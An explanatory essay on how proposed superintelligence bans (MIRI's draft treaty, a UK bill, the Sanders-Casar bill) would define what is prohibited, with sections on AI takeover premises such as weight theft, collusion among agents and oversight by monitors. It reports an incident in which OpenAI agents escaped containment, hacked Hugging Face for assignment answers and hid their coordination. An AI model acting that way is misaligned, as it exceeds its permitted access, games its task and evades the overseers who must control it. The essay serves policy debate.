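# What a ban on developing superintelligence would actually prohibit

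## The proposed bans and what each has to define

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. So far as anyone knows, it does not exist. A weaker notion, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks. People who want a ban on superintelligence mostly fear that humans could not control such a system, and that losing control could end in human extinction. Since late 2025, some of them have moved from asking for a ban to drafting one, which requires them to decide exactly what would be illegal.

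### A demand without a definition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists early signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Steve Bannon.

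The sentence does not define superintelligence or name anyone to enforce the prohibition. The press release describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but that description is not part of what people signed, and the signatories' own comments differ. The actor Stephen Fry takes superintelligence to be, by definition, a power that people could neither understand nor control, which would seem to exclude a highly capable system that followed instructions. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, objects to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines", so for him autonomy matters too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. An open letter can attract signatories with such different views by leaving the term undefined, but a criminal statute would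 have to define it.

### Three drafts and where they stand

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a model treaty, the MIRI draft agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it has fifteen articles and is over fifty pages long. The team wrote it as a bargain between the United States and China that other countries would join later. No state has signed it, and MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it without earlier steps. Its staff outline a slower route that begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

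The campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK bill) with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Sobel said in his speech that superintelligence would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

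The government refused its support the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it did not think a ban was the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). On 23 September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

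The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. It probably did not take place, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a backbench debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems, and promised to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and do not include a ban on superintelligence. Private members' bills rarely become law even when the government is more supportive, and the case for this one is largely that it would put pressure on ministers.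 Sobel has argued that it will "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders-Casar bill) on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) cites as a reason AI companies' admissions that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other firms. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

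The sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced AI, which would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had said the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach" (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). News outlets have reported no hearing or vote since. Unfinished bills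 lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

### The parts of a prohibition

Any ban has to specify the thing it covers, the acts it prohibits, the exceptions it allows, and who decides doubtful cases. Britain's handgun ban, for example, covers roughly any firearm with a barrel under 30 centimetres or a total length under 60 centimetres. It prohibits possessing, buying, making and selling one, among other acts, with exceptions for slaughtering animals and starting races, and the courts decide doubtful cases. A police officer can apply most of the definition by measuring the gun. No comparable measurement exists for superintelligence, and its opponents want the law to work before one is built.

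The three drafts differ on all four points. The UK column follows ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The American column draws mainly on *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

| | MIRI draft agreement | UK bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing banned | Superintelligence; also training runs above a set size and some research | AI able to defeat the state's means of control; also some precursors | AI that outdoes human cognition or could disempower humanity; also a pause on very large models |
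| Acts banned | Developing or deploying it, or letting others in the country do so | Developing, deploying or operating it, or helping its development along | Developing or deploying it |
| Exceptions | Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis; specialised training runs with permission | None for good purposes; a narrow defence for individuals who could not have known and took every reasonable step | The summary mentions none for superintelligence; the pause ends when rules exist |
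| Who decides | An international technical body under a US-Chinese council | The Home Secretary specifies precursors; courts try offences | A new federal department with expert advisers |

All three proposals restrict precursors, meaning abilities or activities short of superintelligence that lead towards it. ControlAI's list covers resources (above all computing power), skills such as hacking and manipulating people, and what it calls accelerants, chiefly the automation of AI research. Casar pointed reporters to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. MIRI's precursors are large training runs and certain lines of research. In practice, these lists may matter more than the definitions of superintelligence, because if superintelligence does not yet exist when a ban takes effect, no company would be breaking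 a ban on superintelligence itself, but many could be working on a precursor.

The exceptions in the MIRI and ControlAI drafts treat a project's purpose differently. The MIRI draft allows a narrow medical project. ControlAI's draft explicitly denies a defence to anyone who intended "to produce benefits of any kind", or whose prohibited work was secondary to other research. This may be less strict than it sounds, because a medical project that never involves a precursor needs no defence.

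A ban's definition is over-inclusive if it covers harmless things and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. An ordinary speed limit is both, since it forbids a careful driver to do 35 on an empty road and permits a drunk one to do 25. Legislators accept this because speed is easier to measure than recklessness. The sponsors of the AI bans also want to avoid over-inclusion. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs, and the Future of Life Institute, in its release, favoured controllable tools for health, energy and education. ControlAI's draft addresses both errors. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they are adequate and why they restrict no more than the threat requires.

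### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It repeats this across trillions of words.

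The first large run of this kind produces a model with broad knowledge but unpolished behavior. Post-training is any further training after that run. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, operate software or work through long problems, often by rewarding successful attempts. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to turn an input into an output. Both a chatbot's reply and a week of unattended work by an AI agent are inference. A law that covers only training therefore leaves out much of what AI companies do.

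Engineers count the computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure measures the total work done, whatever the speed of the machine. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, that is, a 6 followed by 22 zeros. OpenAI's GPT-4, by the estimate MIRI cites, was the first model to pass 10²⁵. Inference needs only about two operations per parameter for each token, or 20 billion per token for the model in the example, although a company that runs thousands of agents day and night can spend more on inference than it spent on training. The attraction of FLOP for a legislator is that a developer can work out the number before the run begins.

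Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit on training computation because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose the computation required halves every year. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 3 × 10²³ five years later, so a limit set between those two figures would block the first version but allow the second. MIRI gives this as its reason for restricting research as well as large training runs.

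### Five test cases

Five imagined projects, each a short step from work that people already do, bring out where one definition parts from another.

1. The record run. A company trains a general-purpose model with more computation than anyone has used before. It wants a better commercial assistant. Its own engineers cannot say beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do.

2. The efficient method. A university group discovers how to train general models with a hundredth of the usual computation. The group tries the method only on small, harmless models and wants to publish it. Once it does, anybody can do with 10²³ FLOP what used to take 10²⁵.

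3. The automated laboratory. A company has its existing models do its AI research: they propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and pick what to try next. For months it trains nothing large, so nearly all the computation is inference. Of the five projects this comes closest to what Burnham warned of on 30 November, AI development with little or no human part in it.

4. The protein model. A laboratory trains a very large model on nothing but protein data, to predict the shapes into which proteins fold. The run takes as much computation as a leading chatbot, but the finished model cannot hold a conversation, write software or make a plan.

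5. The small team. A few programmers download an open model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further on a handful of chips so that it can work longer without supervision. Their run costs a tiny fraction of the original one. They end up with most of the ability that the first developer paid for, plus whatever they have added.

Most supporters of a ban would want to stop or at least inspect the record run but leave the protein model alone, even if both used the same number of FLOP. The university group is a harder case for them because its paper could do more to advance superintelligence than the record run does, even though its members have built nothing dangerous and may never intend to.

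## Why the possibility of sudden takeover makes the line hard to draw

A law aimed at harm would not restrict the university group until somebody misused its efficient training method, whereas the strictest proposals would stop the group before it published. The reason for stopping it early is the possibility of sudden takeover, in which an AI system gains decisive power over humanity before anyone can detect it and react. This fear rests on five premises: that a capable enough system could take control, that the step to such a system could be quick, that a takeover by even one such system anywhere would be irreversible, that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it, and that it might need little hardware. Many people accept some of these premises and reject others.

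Supporters of a ban do not need to be sure that a sudden takeover would happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft agreement, argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

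### Taking control

The premise is that a capable enough system could overpower humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. They argue that a system trained to succeed comes to behave as if it wants things, and that nobody can tell from its billions of parameters what it will pursue in a new situation. It could also think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human has thought of. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, is less certain of disaster but shares the premise. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh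 Patel that the risk of a takeover within the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's central story, an AI steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. People could obstruct each step with, for example, tighter security at AI companies or cheap language models that read the system's messages and memory for signs of plotting. Developing new weapons might require slow experiments. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some might help stop the rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might collude and leave humans out. That answer holds only if alignment is as hard as they think, which nobody has settled.

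The objection makes a ban harder to draft. If obstacles matter, a system's danger depends partly on the world around it, so a model that is harmless in a well-defended country could be fatal in a careless one. The UK bill's definition, AI able to defeat the state's means of control, has this property.

### How quick the step could be

The speed premise is about AI systems that do AI research. Without additional chips, they would find better training methods, which would produce better systems, which would find further improvements. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, the speakers call this a software intelligence explosion and think it would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories.

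In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, debated this with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks such a process will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance of a runaway of this kind at 10–20% over the next three years and thinks it is too early to pause. His median date for full automation is 2040. Even his dates have moved closer since 2025, when he told Patel to expect a full replacement for remote workers in about 2045.

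Whether the loop sustains itself depends on its strength. Suppose that one unit of progress leads, with no extra resources, to another r units, those to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, progress eventually stops, at a total of 1/(1 − r) units. If r is 1 or more, it continues until something else runs short. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the present loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so one unit of progress would grow to at most 1.25 units in total.

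*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also compares the forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task, measured in human working time, their models can finish with 80% success. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high for both companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of sudden jumps, expects people to remain the bottleneck even if AI does every task that anyone can specify, because someone still has to do the ill-defined work between tasks. James Tillman of Forethought adds that some breakthroughs, including the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots), show their benefits only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments could miss them.

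According to the replies, each bottleneck might slow the loop, but none clearly stops it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, reaches the same conclusion. Until this autumn, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains why he now expects it by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI research suits automation because much of it can be scored, for example by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. In response to the objection that progress needs new data, he cites a study he paid for that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement, but it had improved mainly through better filtering and machine-made text. AI researchers do this work now, and an automated researcher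 could take it over.

Naam's figures are good evidence against the forecasts they test, but weaker evidence about the premise itself. They describe models that still work alongside people, and the premise is about what happens once those people are no longer needed. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Erdil's lower number does not settle the policy question either. It is a probability of very fast progress, not of takeover, yet Patel reports that both men thought a serious plan was needed at either probability.

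### One failure, with or without a warning

MIRI thinks this prohibition could not survive a single breach, whereas ordinary law assumes that some people will break it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere. The notes to the draft agreement compare it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and built them too. This is a fair record by arms-control standards, but Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

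People who expect gradual progress reply that there would be warning signs first. Kraus thinks visible disruptions, from job losses to bioterrorism, could easily come before superintelligence, and that alarm could drive governments to act. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan agrees that his view assumes a clear warning sign before it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a warning would be useful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they argue that a real superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then blame the criminal who misused it, or propose a smarter model as the solution. They point out that the COVID pandemic, whatever its origin, did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses deadlier.

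The past year has given both sides some evidence. AI companies admitted that their systems had escaped control, which helped prompt the Sanders-Casar bill, but the bill has apparently not advanced since.

### The wrong run and the small machine

Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Landmark achievements are also a poor guide. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Patel now says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job.

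Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to take over, perhaps like the break between chimpanzee and human intelligence. Kraus replies that nobody has shown such a break exists. If ability rises smoothly instead, developers can learn something about each generation of models from the one before it, and safety methods that worked on one generation have a fair chance of working on the next.

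The hardware premise is the most speculative of the five. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, but better methods keep lowering that number. Scher and colleagues worry that an approach other than today's neural networks might need far fewer, and they accept that their agreement would not survive such a discovery. Tillman's point about scale counts against this worry, because if the best ideas work only on large machines, a small group is less likely to stumble on one.

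### Six demands on a definition

Someone who accepts all five premises needs a definition that does the following.

1. It binds before the system exists. If the step is quick and the result irreversible, a court that waits for a finished superintelligence will never sit. Waiting also makes the rules more intrusive. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, or that can largely automate AI research, Scher and colleagues say that governments would have to control inference as well as training.
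2. It covers precursors, since these are the only things that anyone can break the law with beforehand.
3. It leaves a margin. If nobody knows which run is the fatal one, the line has to stand well short of the best guess.
4. It reaches small actors, in case the hardware premise is right.
5. It tolerates no single breach. A loophole that lets through one project in a thousand would be a minor flaw in tax law and a fatal one here.
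6. It changes as methods change, because each discovery can make a safe activity dangerous.

All six push towards a wider or more flexible line. But most of what people ask of a good prohibition calls for a narrower or more fixed one, because they want to know in advance what is illegal and want the law to leave harmless work alone.

### "Materially advance toward ASI"

This conflict appears in the first article of the MIRI draft. Besides banning superintelligence itself, the article forbids each country to carry out or allow "activities that materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". In their notes, Scher and colleagues compare this with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an earlier attempt to stop a dangerous technology in advance. The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which an inspector can judge from the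 device and its blueprints. But it does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, and MIRI wants an agreement that prevents accidental superintelligence too. Because the point of no return is unknown, the draft restricts work that leads toward it.

"Materially" has no numerical threshold. To apply the word, an official would have to judge progress towards a system that nobody has built, by a route that nobody knows. The university group's hundredfold saving surely counts, and a faster chip or a paper on the mathematics of optimisation might too. The small team's run may or may not count, depending on whether working longer without supervision is a material step. The protein model probably wouldn't count, unless its engineers discover a training technique that also works for text.

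The words "as described in this Agreement" limit the clause, which could otherwise cover all of computer science, by tying it to later articles. Those articles limit training runs, restrict certain research and allow a technical body to revise the details, so a company can read them and know roughly what is prohibited. But a dangerous activity missing from them is arguably lawful until somebody adds it, which fits poorly with the demand that not even one breach occur. Without those words, the clause would cover an unforeseen project, but its engineers could not have known that they were breaking the rules.

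The draft's definition of AI has the same problem. Scher and colleagues adapted it from Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, and they acknowledge that it may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent a method outside the definition and advance it quickly. The draft's limit on computation also leaves a margin wide enough to prohibit repeating a training run that led to no takeover. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow for a new model.

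Governments can accept some of this vagueness in a treaty, because the parties can argue over a phrase and let a technical body settle it. A criminal statute has to make clear beforehand what conduct could lead to prison, so the British and American bills can rely less on a word like "materially".

### What changes if a premise goes

Each premise that a lawmaker rejects makes the line easier to draw.

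| Premise rejected | What the definition could give up | Test case most affected |
|---|---|---|
| A system could take control | The ban on superintelligence as such; rules on misuse and accidents remain | All five, none of which needs stopping in advance on this ground |
| The step could be quick | Most limits on precursors, in favour of tests on finished models | The efficient method, which the group could publish |
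| One system is irreversible | Zero tolerance; penalties and repairs could follow a breach | The small team, which might face a fine instead of a prior ban |
| Nobody can tell which run | Most of the margin | The record run, if a forecast showed it to be safe |
| Little hardware might suffice | Rules for people without large clusters of chips | The small team, which could carry on |

How a ban should be worded depends most on how fast AI is expected to progress. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's essay on the danger of superintelligence, argues that its case for not building superintelligence relies on very fast progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast it will get there. A person can accept the first and reject the second. Someone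 who expects slow progress can allow the largest training run yet, test the finished model, and forbid the next run if the model comes too close to the prohibited level of capability. A definition based on capability then works much like a safety standard for aircraft. The test would have to come before release, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Even so, Narayanan, a leading gradualist, would closely monitor one precursor, closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He considers it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His position on automated AI research is therefore not far from that of the strictest treaty.

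Others accept the premise about speed but don't call for an indefinite halt. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, recommends in *AI 2040* that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research but allows slower progress. Several companies in different countries would reach similar abilities, so that none gained an overwhelming lead, and each side could destroy the other's newly built computing power if the deal collapsed. Such a deal would eventually allow superintelligence but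 prohibit reaching it too fast, so the drafters would need a way to measure the pace of AI progress instead of a definition of its endpoint.

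## Defining superintelligence by what a system can do

Most drafters have still tried to define superintelligence, usually with a capability definition, which is based on what a system can do. Some of these definitions compare the system with humans, while others depend on how much harm it could do, regardless of its intelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill contains a test of each kind and bans any system that meets either.

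### Comparison with humans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the debate much of its vocabulary, defines superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans across "virtually all domains of interest". This breadth requirement excludes a chess program that no human can beat but that can do nothing else. Bostrom was writing philosophy, so he did not need to specify how far a system must exceed human performance.

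American legislators have set lower thresholds. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make officials assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, can run on their own for long periods and might modify themselves to evade human control. Sanders and Casar's bill, according to their summary, would ban any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that somebody could easily modify to have them. The summary's definition does not require autonomy or self-modification.

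The sponsors have used several wordings. They published the summary before the bill, and Stan paraphrases the bill's test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which is narrower. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios reports that Sanders himself wrote of a mind "smarter than any human" and able to operate "independently beyond our control".

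| Wording | How far above humans | Which humans | How much of cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Future of Life Institute press release | Outperforms | All humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| 2025 Senate bill | Matches or exceeds | Unspecified | Most domains |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Matches or exceeds | Unspecified | A broad range of domains or tasks |
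| Sanders-Casar bill, in Stan's paraphrase | Beats | Unspecified | Most domains or tasks |

As Roll Call notes, people generally use "superintelligence" to mean something beyond AGI, but the summary's use of the word "match" would extend the ban to AGI.

### Which humans, and at which tasks

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, and speakers compared such systems with human ability in different ways (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger meant AI "far superior to the best human brains". Lord Tarassenko used a Google DeepMind scale on which level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person and level 5 outperforms everybody. Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic on systems "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". The peers could discuss the subject without agreeing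 on one of these standards, but a court would need a single standard to convict anyone.

Suppose experts list 100 cognitive tasks. A new system beats the typical adult at 92 of them, the typical professional at 60 and the best human alive at 25. Suppose also that "a broad range" means at least 25 tasks, "most" at least 51 and "virtually all" at least 95.

| Compared with | A broad range | Most | Virtually all |
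|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Banned | Banned | Lawful |
| Typical professional | Banned | Banned | Lawful |
| Best human | Banned | Lawful | Lawful |

The same system is illegal under five of the nine readings. The result also depends on how the experts divide up the list. Suppose mathematics is one of the 25 tasks at which the system beats the best human. If mathematics is split into 60 branches and the system wins at all of them, the same system now beats the best human at 84 of 159 tasks, or 53%, which counts as "most".

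It is also unclear what counts as cognitive. The Bishop of Hereford told the Lords that their decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence. If wisdom is a cognitive task, a company's lawyers could argue that its machine fails at it, and there is no accepted test of wisdom to prove them wrong.

### Tools and copies

None of these wordings specifies what tools the humans can use. A mathematician can do much more with last year's best AI than with a pencil. If the law lets the humans use AI, the standard rises with every lawful model released, and a company could make its systems much more capable in small steps without any of them far surpassing a person who uses its previous model.

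The definition must also specify whether "a system" means one copy of a model or all the copies running together. A model with the ability of an ordinary professional doesn't exceed the best humans at anything. But a million copies of it, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would do 50 million years of professional work in a year, and their owner might reasonably expect them to outdo any human organisation. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited an incident in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, while trying to hide their coordination. An examiner who studied one agent at a time could have missed what the group was able to do. But if the law counts all the copies together, a lawful model becomes unlawful when its owner rents enough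 chips, so the definition effectively limits inference.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

Without the modification clause in the summary, a company could build a forbidden system, train it to refuse certain requests, and present it as harmless, even though a few hours of further training would restore its abilities. The clause also applies to the original open model in the fifth test case. If a small team can turn that model into a banned system on a handful of chips, it was already a banned system when its developer published it.

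The word "easily" doesn't specify how much a modification may cost or who would be making it. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and someone could make it meet the definition with another 10²². That is a thousandth of the original compute, which a large company could easily afford but a household could not. Some modifications require no training, such as giving the model better software tools or more time to work on each problem.

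The clause also lets a model's legal status change while its owner does nothing. When somebody publishes a cheap new way to improve models, every model it works on becomes illegal. People who fear a sudden takeover would see this as an advantage because they want the legal limit to change as methods do. But a developer whose model is already on thousands of strangers' computers would find it nearly impossible to comply. The new agency proposed by Sanders and Casar would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but it could hardly reach all those copies. Press accounts of the bill's text do not mention the clause, though perhaps only for brevity.

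### Whether today's models are already superintelligent in law

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, a theoretical physics test that Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. But Patel says GPT-6 still cannot do his video editor's job.

If there are many jobs like the video editor's, the model falls well short of Bostrom's definition. Those jobs hardly matter under the summary's wording, because a broad range can have large gaps in it. A model that does research mathematics and physics, writes software and drafts competent prose in many languages matches human performance across a broad range on any ordinary reading. The summary's test would therefore ban products already on sale. A prosecutor could use Brockman's remark in September that Astra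 might count as AGI as evidence.

The narrower wording in Stan's paraphrase is harder to apply. Whether a current model beats humans in most domains depends on which humans it is compared with and which domains are listed, as in the table of 100 tasks. Informed people also disagree widely about how capable AI is in general. In January, only about seven months before Brockman's remark, Lord Tarassenko put general-purpose AI at level 1 of DeepMind's scale, the level of an unskilled person. The physics results suggest that level 1 is now much too low for at least some kinds of work.

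Critics immediately noticed how broad the proposal was. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wrote on the day of the announcement that it went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but he objects to a permanent ban by one country. His post reproduces a widely read message in which another commentator, Andrew Curran, said the bill would ban systems able to match human cognitive performance.

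Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes another argument that the bill would ban today's models. The bill also bans systems with any of six precursor characteristics, one of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the bill bans those models whether or not they are superintelligent, which makes this a stronger objection than an argument about the meaning of "human cognitive performance".

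Casar has denied that the bill would pause all AI, but his denial would be true even if the bill banned every leading model. The bill's licensing scheme is better evidence of a narrower intention. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build advanced AI, as Stan explains, and the new department's approval before they released it to the public. Congress would have little reason to license advanced systems if the permanent ban already covered all of them, so a court might well read "superintelligence" to mean something above the present models. But the precursor clause, read literally, would also leave nothing to license, so the sponsors would have to rewrite both provisions for this defence to work. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, according to Reason, and such a bill could omit a definition of superintelligence.

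### Power to do harm

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which avoids comparing tasks one by one. Sanders and Casar use a similar test as their alternative to the human comparison. In their summary, the test covers systems able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". In Stan's paraphrase of the bill, it also covers humanity's destruction.

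ControlAI's UK bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with humans. Under section 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it could do "serious damage" to British security through its ability to disable, supplant, subvert or "circumvent" certain human authorities. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Sobel and ControlAI had used another wording in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI believes the amendment could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

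All these wordings are attractive because they name what people fear. Kraus's objection that intelligence is not the same as power doesn't apply to them, because they define superintelligence by power. A machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could do nothing else would remain lawful. A company also couldn't avoid the ban by showing that its system is bad at editing video.

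A system can plan a catastrophe by writing text, but to carry one out it needs access to computers, money or people willing to follow its instructions. A drafter therefore has to decide whether to judge the model alone on an isolated machine or with whatever it could acquire after an escape. Almost no system would meet the definition if judged in isolation, while judging what it could do after an escape requires a long chain of guesses about how banks, armies and internet companies would respond.

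The word "undermining" is too weak in the American summary, which includes undermining the US government among the ways to disempower humanity. In the everyday sense, a flood of false stories about an election undermines a government, and existing models can write those stories. The sponsors presumably meant something on the scale of a coup, and a judge would probably read it that way because "overthrowing" appears next to "undermining". Deleting "undermining" would have removed the ambiguity.

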